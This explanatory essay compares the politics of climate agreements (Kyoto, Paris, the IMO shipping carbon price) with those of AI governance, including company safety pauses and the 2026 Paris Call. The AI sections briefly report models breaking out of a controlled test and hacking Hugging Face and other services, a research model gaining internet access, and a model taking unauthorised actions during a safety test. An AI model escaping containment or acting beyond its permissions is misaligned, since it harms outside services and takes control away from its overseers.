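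An agreement could apply to every country and still require very different things of each. In 2013, negotiators in Warsaw considered a text, reproduced by TWN, that invited all parties to prepare "nationally determined commitments". China and India thought only rich countries should have commitments, so the parties changed the word to "contributions". Each country would decide what to offer.

A year later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then (White House's *FACT SHEET*). China had never before given a date for its emissions to stop rising, according to EESI (2014), a Washington research institute.

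The targets were still very unequal. The United States promised a specific cut, while China promised that its emissions would stop growing five years later, at a level it did not name. Mitch McConnell, who in 1997 had wanted the same emission levels and timetables for every nation, was about to become Senate majority leader. He called the deal an "unrealistic plan" (Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014)) and complained that China would not have to do anything for 16 years.

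### Universal membership and unenforced pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress. Each new pledge should go further than the last. But countries choose the size and form of their pledges and face no penalty for missing them. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

American politics is one reason the agreement is so mild. A treaty with binding targets would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, and Obama had no prospect of getting them. On the last day in Paris, American negotiators found that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt targets for their whole economies, and insisted on changing it to "should". Obama could then join on his own authority, which he did in September 2016, alongside China.

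The ten-state example shows what governments gave up to get every state to join. Each cut costs 5 and returns only 1 to the state that makes it, so a state that can choose its own pledge will not pledge a full cut. But suppose the first fifth of each cut is free, because it comes from closing old power stations that were about to shut anyway, and the other four fifths cost 5. Every state then pledges and makes a fifth of the cut, and each gains 2. If all ten made the full cut, each would gain 5. Every state joins the weaker agreement and none has a reason to leave, but they would have made the same cuts without it.

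Paris may do better than this if regular public pledges put pressure on governments, or if one country's pledge builds support for action in another. So far, its results fall well short of its goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Borenstein (2026), in *UN projections say world is losing ground*, reports the UN Environment Programme's estimate that the world will warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and by 2.8°C on its current path. Enforcing every pledge would therefore reduce warming by only about 0.2°C, so the bigger problem is that governments have pledged too little.

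### The first American withdrawal

On 1 June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Much of his speech was about the economic cost. He cited a consultancy's forecast that meeting the American target could eliminate 2.7 million jobs by 2025, and said that by 2040 meeting the target would reduce iron and steel production by 38% and coal production by 86%. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, judged that his claim about lost jobs and closed factories rested on a flawed study.

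He also complained that China could increase its emissions for 13 years and build hundreds of coal plants, while India could double its coal production by 2020 and had made its participation depend on "billions and billions and billions of dollars" in aid. The 13 years were the time left until 2030, the date China had chosen for itself. PolitiFact pointed out that the agreement does not allow or forbid particular actions such as building coal plants, so it did not forbid the United States from building them either.

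Parts of the speech sound like a fear of relative gains. Trump called the agreement "less about the climate and more about other countries gaining a financial advantage". But he meant allies as well as China. He complained that "even Europe" could go on building coal plants. He also said that the countries urging the United States to stay had hurt it through trade and, in many cases, contributed too little to its military alliance. As in 1997, the advantage he described was largely American jobs and factories moving abroad.

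His other objections had little to do with unequal pledges. He said that even full compliance would reduce warming by only 0.2°C, which would make the agreement pointless however governments divided the effort. Researchers at MIT, the apparent source of the figure, said he had misunderstood their work. He also objected to paying into the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, and to letting foreign leaders influence the American economy.

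If the American target was too expensive, Trump could have replaced it with a weaker one. Lawyers disagreed about whether the agreement permitted this, and he said staying in would expose the country to "massive legal liability", so his administration may have feared lawsuits at home. But no other country could have penalised the United States. The agreement also wasn't costing American factories much in 2017. Obama's main rule for cutting emissions from power stations had never taken effect, because the Supreme Court had suspended it in February 2016.

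Trump promised to seek better terms, but his administration never seriously tried to negotiate them. The US withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021 (21st Century Chronicle).

### Leaving Paris again, and then the convention

Trump ordered a second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He told supporters that the United States would not "sabotage our own industries while China pollutes with impunity", according to DW. *Trump slams China as he pulls US out of Paris climate agreement*, in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, noted that he did not blame India this time.

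The order, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Federal Register, 2025), names neither country. It says such agreements must not "unduly or unfairly burden the United States", and that they send taxpayers' money to countries that do not need or deserve it. Formal orders often avoid naming rivals, so the omission doesn't prove China was unimportant. But the order's reasons would apply to almost any climate agreement that cost the United States money.

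In January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, even though Xi had promised in September 2025 to cut China's emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought the target weak, but it was China's first promise of an absolute cut across its whole economy.

Although the convention sets no binding limit on American emissions, it places the United States among the countries that should lead and pay, so Americans could still object to unequal treatment. But Trump withdrew the country from the convention along with 65 other bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They include the UN's climate science panel, but also the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Secretary of State Marco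 Rubio defended the decision by saying, "We seek cooperation where it serves our people" (Washington Examiner's *Trump pulls US from UN’s ‘premier’ agreement on climate change* (2026)). The withdrawals seem to reflect a general distrust of international organisations, which better terms from China would do little to overcome.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving the notice recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). As of December 2026, it remains a party to the UN climate convention, which it will leave on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It will then be the only country outside the convention, as a group of Democrats in Congress complained in SEEC's *The US Will Stand Alone Outside the World’s Climate Treaty* (2026). In November, 18 members of the House of Representatives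 went to COP31 in Antalya to press for a return to the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)). A later president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new Senate vote.

Borenstein reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70% of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions rose. The other major economies cut their emissions or at least slowed the growth in them. The United States can therefore expect other countries to keep making cuts without it, which it could not expect when it rejected Kyoto in 2001, so free riding is a more plausible motive now than it was then. But a free rider wants other countries to act, and the Trump administration has tried hard to stop them from acting on shipping.

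### A carbon price for every ship

Countries' Paris pledges do not cover international shipping, which produces around 3% of the world's emissions (Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). These emissions are hard to assign to a country because a Greek company may own a ship, register it in Panama and use it to carry Chinese goods to California.

Exempting developing countries would also have failed. If only ships registered in rich countries had to pay, owners could re-register them in Panama or Liberia and operate them as before. The leakage rate could approach 100% even if no factories or jobs moved.

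The IMO avoids this problem by applying its pollution rules to ships of every flag. Governments inspect foreign ships in their ports, and parties to the main pollution treaty must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than ships from parties. The relevant part of that treaty has 108 parties, which account for 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage (IMO, 2025). A government therefore can't easily exempt its ships from a new rule it opposes.

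In April 2025, governments approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would use this system to put a price on emissions. It would cover ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide. Each ship would have to reduce its fuel intensity, the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy it uses, including those from producing the fuel.

Ships would face two targets, both measured against the 2008 average. The base target would require a 4% reduction by 2028 and 30% by 2035, and the stricter target would require 17% and 43% by the same years (Port Technology's *IMO approves global shipping net-zero regulations* (2025)). A ship that met the stricter target would owe nothing, and one that beat it would earn surplus units that it could save or transfer to other ships. A ship that missed the stricter target would have to make up the difference,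 for instance by buying "remedial units". These would cost $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target.

Suppose a ship emits 100,000 tonnes a year using fuel exactly as dirty as the 2008 average, and buys remedial units for everything it owes. Governments have not set prices for the years after 2030, so the last column assumes prices stay the same.

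| | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions above the base target, at $380 a tonne | 4,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| Emissions between the two targets, at $100 a tonne | 13,000 tonnes | 13,000 tonnes |
| Total payment | $2.8 million | $12.7 million |
| Average for each tonne emitted | $28 | $127 |

The charge is small at first because the ship pays only for emissions above its targets. If the ship carries 100,000 containers a year, the charge adds $28 to the cost of shipping each one in 2028 and $127 in 2035. Many containers hold goods worth tens of thousands of dollars.

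The money would go into a fund that rewards low-emission ships and helps developing countries, especially small islands and the poorest states. The framework compensates poorer countries with money, as the Montreal Protocol did, but their ships pay the same charge as everyone else's.

### American threats and the October 2025 vote

Sixty-three countries voted for the draft in April 2025, including China, India, Japan and every EU member (gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). Saudi Arabia, which had demanded the vote, opposed the draft, as did about a dozen other oil producers, including Russia (BBC's *Global breakthrough to tackle shipping emissions*). The United States had already walked out of the talks (ESG Today's *International Agreement Reached to Decarbonize Global Shipping, as U.S. Walks Out*).

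China had now accepted a binding charge on the same terms as everyone else, so American officials could not object that it was exempt and argued instead that it would benefit from the rules. In August 2025, Rubio, Lutnick and two other cabinet members wrote in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the framework would "conveniently benefit China" because ships would need expensive fuels that were not yet available in sufficient quantity. They did not explain why expensive fuels would help China in particular. They may have been thinking of Chinese shipyards, which build more than half of the world's new ships and would receive many of the orders for cleaner ones. In October, Vern Buchanan, a Republican congressman from Florida, and Blazer warned in *America Must Reject the Global Carbon Tax* (2025) that the plan would "hand China an enormous strategic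 victory".

Most of the cabinet members' statement was about American costs and industries. They called the framework a tax on Americans and said it would shut out liquefied natural gas (LNG) and biofuels, in which American industry leads. They exaggerated in places. They wrote that "even small vessels would incur millions of dollars in fees", but the smallest ships would be exempt, and a ship emitting 10,000 tonnes a year would owe about $280,000 in 2028 on the assumptions in the table. LNG is cleaner than fuel oil, so ships that burned it could generally meet the base target in the early years. But they would have to pay more as the targets tightened, which gave American gas exporters a real reason to object.

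The statement ended with a warning that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed. On 10 October 2025 the State Department threatened any country that voted for it, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. The possible penalties included visa restrictions, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. The United States was threatening countries for adopting an environmental agreement, whereas the Montreal Protocol had imposed trade penalties on countries that stayed out of one. The United States could stay out of Kyoto without blocking other countries, but under the shipping rules its exporters and importers would pay for dirty fuel whether or not it approved.

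A week later, governments met to adopt the framework but voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*). Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained. China and India voted for the delay. China's vote suggests that its leaders did not expect the framework to bring them an enormous strategic victory, although they may have wanted to avoid another dispute with Washington.

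### The second postponement

After talks in early September 2026, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was largely intact, despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. Governments met again in London, in talks that ended on 4 December, but did not vote on it. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

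They agreed instead on an outline for a new text. The text would begin with one target for all ships and split it into two at a date still to be decided. It would also let companies that miss the target invest in clean shipping projects rather than pay into the fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A company might then earn a return on the money it owed for polluting, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027.

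According to Carbon Brief, China, the EU, Brazil and the small island states still back the original framework. The World Resources Institute blames "a handful of countries" for the delay (*Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). The United States rejects any mandatory carbon price and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would include LNG (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

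### Was China's exemption a pretext?

One reading of this history is that American opponents never wanted any limit on emissions, and that China's exemption gave them a respectable reason to refuse. The best evidence for this is the shipping talks, where the American government still refused even though China was willing to pay the same charge and shipowners could not avoid it by changing flags. The American complaint about China also changed as the terms did. In 2001 the complaint was that China had no target, in 2017 that its target was too easy, and in 2025 that it would profit from a rule that applied to everyone.

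Another reading, which has some merit, is that Paris never removed the original fear of competition because it replaced an exemption with unequal pledges. China's pledge allowed its emissions to rise until about 2030, and they rose by roughly a fifth between 2015 and 2024. A Pennsylvania steelworker who feared Chinese competition in 1997 had little reason to feel safer in 2015. Paris would not have satisfied Senator Byrd either, since he wanted developing countries to accept binding commitments.

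But unequal pledges cannot explain the American position on shipping, where everyone would face the same charge. They are also a weak explanation for leaving Paris, because the United States could have made its own pledge as easy as China's. A fear of relative gains might explain both decisions if American officials believed that China would gain more even under equal rules, since it builds so many of the ships, solar panels and batteries that a cleaner economy needs. Buchanan and Blazer come close to this argument. If it were right, the United States would accept a climate agreement only if it also held back Chinese industry. However, the Trump administration prefers a voluntary scheme that includes LNG, which suggests that it cares at least as much about selling American gas.

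The word "pretext" is still unfair to many of the Americans who objected to Kyoto. Clinton would not submit Kyoto, which exempted China, to the Senate, but Obama, from the same party, joined the Paris Agreement, which included China. China's participation made an agreement easier for Democratic presidents to defend, though we can't tell whether they would have stayed out without it. Trump then withdrew from Paris, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. China's pledges became somewhat stronger over those years, so they cannot explain the US reversals. As in Canada and Australia, which party governed mattered more.

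The Senate, where the demand for Chinese limits began, has never voted on whether to approve the Paris Agreement. Obama and Biden both avoided asking for a vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have dropped their objections once China had a target.

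## The same argument in AI policy

Opponents of limits on AI argue that a country or company that slows down will lose the lead to rivals that do not. The rival they have in mind is usually China, as in the climate debate. Their reasons for worrying about losing the lead vary, but can be sorted in the same way as the arguments against Kyoto.

### What governments and companies fear

The American government often speaks of relative gains. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In an executive order against state AI laws that December, President Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy. A month later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, told his staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning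 AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Unlike the senators in the Byrd-Hagel debate, these officials link the contest to military power.

American chip policy is better evidence than speeches. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions cost American companies revenue to hold a rival back, which a government interested only in its own economic gains would have no reason to do. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. His administration seems to care about China's relative gains, but it was willing to accept some in exchange for revenue.

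American officials also object to cost and to foreign control. In the December order, Trump complained that start-ups would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and criticised European rules that burden American technology companies. Most European governments are American allies, so this complaint is about cost. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. That objection, like Senator Hagel's to foreign inspectors, would remain even if China accepted the same limits.

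European institutions mostly worry about growth, so their objection to AI regulation is to its absolute cost. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over and promised to cut red tape. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package meant to make European business more competitive. Europe is behind both the United States and China in AI, but its officials rarely suggest that an American lead would endanger them militarily.

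In public, Chinese leaders complain about being shut out of AI, and seldom argue that their own rules will hand the lead to America. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. China was then under American chip controls, so it had an obvious interest in wider access. Its leaders may still worry in private that strict rules would slow Chinese companies.

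Companies sometimes present their own costs as a danger to the country. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American companies could not train on copyrighted work. The argument may be right, but OpenAI had a reason to want permission for such training regardless of Chinese competition, because it would have saved the company a great deal of money in licence fees.

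Some AI developers have described the problem that free riding causes. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A company that would slow down only if everyone else did has good reason to ask for such a mechanism.

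### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with one that contained no such unconditional promise.

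Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

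Only the second reason has much to do with competitors. The first is about evidence, and the third would apply even to a company with no rivals.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives competition as the first reason for the change, describing it as a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

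This is a very strong form of the leakage argument. In effect, Anthropic claimed that a pause by one company could have a leakage rate above 100% and make matters worse. That is possible if the company that pauses is much more careful than those that overtake it. But Anthropic had no measurement to support this claim, and acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen".

The new policy does promise delay in two cases. Anthropic will delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts. It will also delay if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. Suppose Anthropic is level with two competitors, one of which has weak safeguards. Neither condition is met, so Anthropic has not promised to wait. This may well be the usual situation in a close race.

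These conditions make Anthropic look less like a free rider, because a free rider would want to keep going while everyone else was careful. They also require little of Anthropic unless its competitors change. In experiments by Aklin and colleagues, conditional climate pledges did not persuade the public abroad, and it is unknown whether such promises have more influence on AI companies.

Anthropic's other explanations were more commercial. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stops training may lose customers and investors as well as influence over safety, and it is hard for outsiders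 to separate the commercial concern from the safety one.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some people now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He thinks blaming competitive pressure alone is too simple, but not wrong. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

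### OpenAI pauses alone

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At publication, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other Astra projects could not resume until they met new security standards. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

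OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring its models now used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's work, so its share of the company's total computing is smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, so they have no new reason to switch to a competitor.

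In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It has since resumed frontier training without live internet access.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before 18 August 2026 | 20 September to 1 October 2026 |
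| Length | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What prompted it | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's possible cyber capabilities | A research model's access to the internet |

OpenAI stopped although no law or agreement bound its competitors to do the same. Since April 2025, its own safety framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

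Anthropic at first said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after one of its models took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. This pause came six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

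These pauses show that leading companies can stop important work for a few weeks without waiting for China or for each other, but not that a company would stop for a year. The companies also faced part of the danger themselves. A developer whose models hack other businesses can expect lawsuits, angry customers and government investigations, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Like the United States on ozone, each may have gained enough from its own restraint to act alone. A company has less reason to prevent harms that would fall mostly on other people.

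Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The companies decided for themselves what to stop, when to stop and when to start again.

### Catching up is different from leakage

In AI, leakage means development, investment or use moving from places or firms under a restriction to those outside it. There seems to be no published leakage rate for AI to compare with those for carbon. For limits on training, it isn't even clear what unit leakage would be measured in.

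People also use "leakage" to describe a shrinking lead, which is a different problem. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one and pauses for three. Its lead falls to three months even if the Chinese company does exactly what it would have done anyway. That loss matters a great deal to a government worried about relative gains, but it isn't leakage. Leakage would require the Chinese company to speed up because of the pause, for example by hiring the American company's staff or buying chips with revenue from customers who switched to it.

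The pause could even slow the Chinese company down. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. A developer that learns from the leader's models has less to learn if the leader stops releasing new ones. This would reduce leakage, as the spread of clean technology does in climate policy.

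### Users who switch models

AI users can switch to foreign models more easily than factories can move abroad. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this use a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

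The companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. American safety rules had not driven the companies away, so the report does not show leakage. But it suggests that leakage could be large if a rule made American models much more expensive or less useful. Many business users seem willing to switch, although the chairs warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

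Italy offers a rare measurement of how users respond when a government restricts a model. Its data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for most of April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the software site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Many users apparently regained access to ChatGPT within days. But the ban covered only Italy while ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries, and the study did not measure how much use moved to other models.

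The harm from switching would depend on which model users switched to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule leads American companies to refuse 100 million risky requests a month, and users take 30 million of them to a foreign model. Measured by use, the leakage rate is 30%. If the foreign model's answers are twice as likely to cause harm because its safeguards are weaker, the leakage rate measured by harm is 60%. In that case, the rule would increase total harm if more than half of the requests moved.

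### Investors, staff and training

The best evidence on investment comes from a different law, the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals before and after that date and found that investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. Some investors may have moved their money to the United States, which would be leakage, but others may simply not have invested it. We also can't learn much from a law on personal data about the effect of safety rules that apply to a handful of large AI developers.

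The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models only since August 2025, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on where companies locate yet. The Act gives developers little reason to move, because it covers models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based. The legislators explained in the preamble that copyright obligations had to apply wherever a model was trained, so that no company could gain an advantage in the European market from lower standards elsewhere. A company can still avoid the rules by keeping a product out of Europe. Meta decided in 2024 to withhold some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. This disadvantaged European users, but Meta did not move its research.

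California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, passed a law in September 2025 requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither company left, but this is weak evidence about how they would respond to stricter rules, because publishing a safety framework costs much less than delaying a model. The evidence from the early years of Europe's carbon market is weak for a similar reason, since carbon prices were low.

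There seem to be no measurements of how safety rules affect where AI researchers work. Researchers change jobs for pay, computing power, colleagues and visas, so the effect of a safety rule would be hard to isolate. More than a thousand employees of the leading developers signed a letter asking for a way to slow down, so some researchers may prefer a more cautious employer, although the usual assumption is that a company that slows down will lose its best people to one that does not.

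AI training has already moved abroad in response to a restriction, though it was an export control on chips rather than a safety rule. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so that their company could train a model there on rented servers with Nvidia chips. American export controls had made such chips hard to obtain in China. A developer can evidently move training to another country by carrying its data there, as long as enough chips and electricity are available. There is no reliable total for how much Chinese training has moved abroad in this way.

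A court case in London also shows why it can matter where a model is trained. Getty Images accused Stability AI, a British company, of copying its photographs to train an image generator. In June 2025 Getty dropped that part of its claim because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Outcomes like this give developers a reason to train in countries with looser copyright law, though the case does not prove that Stability AI chose its servers for that reason.

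### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It gave governments and companies a chance to accept some common commitments without waiting for every rival to do the same.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. It notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

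Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, to share information about serious incidents and to protect whistleblowers. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, to have ways of shutting down their models even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines, no penalties and no shared limit on how dangerous a model may be. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

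OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the Call without Google because its promises would hardly slow them down. OpenAI had already built a system for halting risky training. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that either company would accept a burdensome limit that did not bind its competitors, or that it would refuse one.

It is also unclear why the two largest AI powers stayed out. China had signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, along with 57 other countries, while the United States and Britain had refused (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025)). By November 2026 the Dutch list included Britain but not China. The later text calls for much more information about advanced models, which may have deterred China.

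Even the host wanted to speed up AI development as well as make it safer, and those aims are compatible as long as safety rules cost little. On 2 December Macron's office published another appeal, this time about leadership and competitiveness (Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026)). The next day he urged Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)).

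### Chatham House on the deadlock

The most detailed account of why governments have agreed so little is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House. It argues that binding cooperation is close to impossible under present conditions. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Both governments hope that far more capable AI will bring an advantage no rival could match, and fear what would happen if the other developed it first.

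That last point is about relative gains, but most of the other obstacles they describe are not, and would remain even if Washington and Beijing stopped worrying about each other. The EU has retreated from strict regulation because it faces pressure from industry, wants growth and fears American retaliation. Poorer countries and middle powers are reluctant to adopt rules that might cut off their access to American or Chinese technology. Companies resist expensive requirements and know far more about their models than regulators do.

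The claim about American incentives is too strong. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, but not China's. If American officials fear Chinese AI as much as they say, an agreement that reliably limited both countries could benefit them greatly. Making it reliable would be difficult, given China's objection to inspections.

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may act only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They recommend preparing for one by drafting treaty texts, giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to respond, and setting up direct lines of communication between rival governments.

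Wilkinson and colleagues published this in March 2026, before the hacks and pauses of the summer. Those incidents led the companies involved to stop some of their training and helped bring several governments to Paris in November, but they did not lead the United States or China to join even a voluntary declaration. The incidents may have been too small to be the kind of crisis Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind, since the damage was limited and the companies regained control of their models.

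## Ozone, climate and AI compared

An agreement to limit advanced AI would resemble the ozone treaty in some ways and the climate agreements in others. The table compares the features that helped or hindered those earlier negotiations.

| | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | A few chemical companies and their governments | Every large economy, with China and the US producing a little over 40% of emissions | A few developers, mostly American or Chinese, and a few chip suppliers |
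| Is restraint worthwhile for one state alone? | Yes for the US, on the EPA's estimates | Only for the cheapest cuts | Yes for cheap precautions, doubtful for a long pause |
| Substitutes | Companies found them within a few years | Cheap for electricity, expensive for steel and cement | None yet for the most capable models |
| Can members deny outsiders the gains? | Not an intact ozone layer, but they can withhold CFCs and markets | Not a stable climate, but they can charge for imports | Not a lower risk of catastrophe, but they can withhold chips and models |
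| Verification | Trade records and air samples | Fuel statistics and satellites | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Speed | Years | Decades | Months |
| Value of a lead | Small and commercial | Mostly commercial | Commercial and perhaps military |

### Few developers, but two main rivals

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading developers and a dozen or two states that matter. AI looks more like ozone in this respect. The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few governments could therefore restrict AI training in most of the world, whereas no group that small could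 restrict the burning of coal.

This concentration may not last. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more companies could afford it. An agreement would have to cover more developers each year or keep lowering its limit on computing power.

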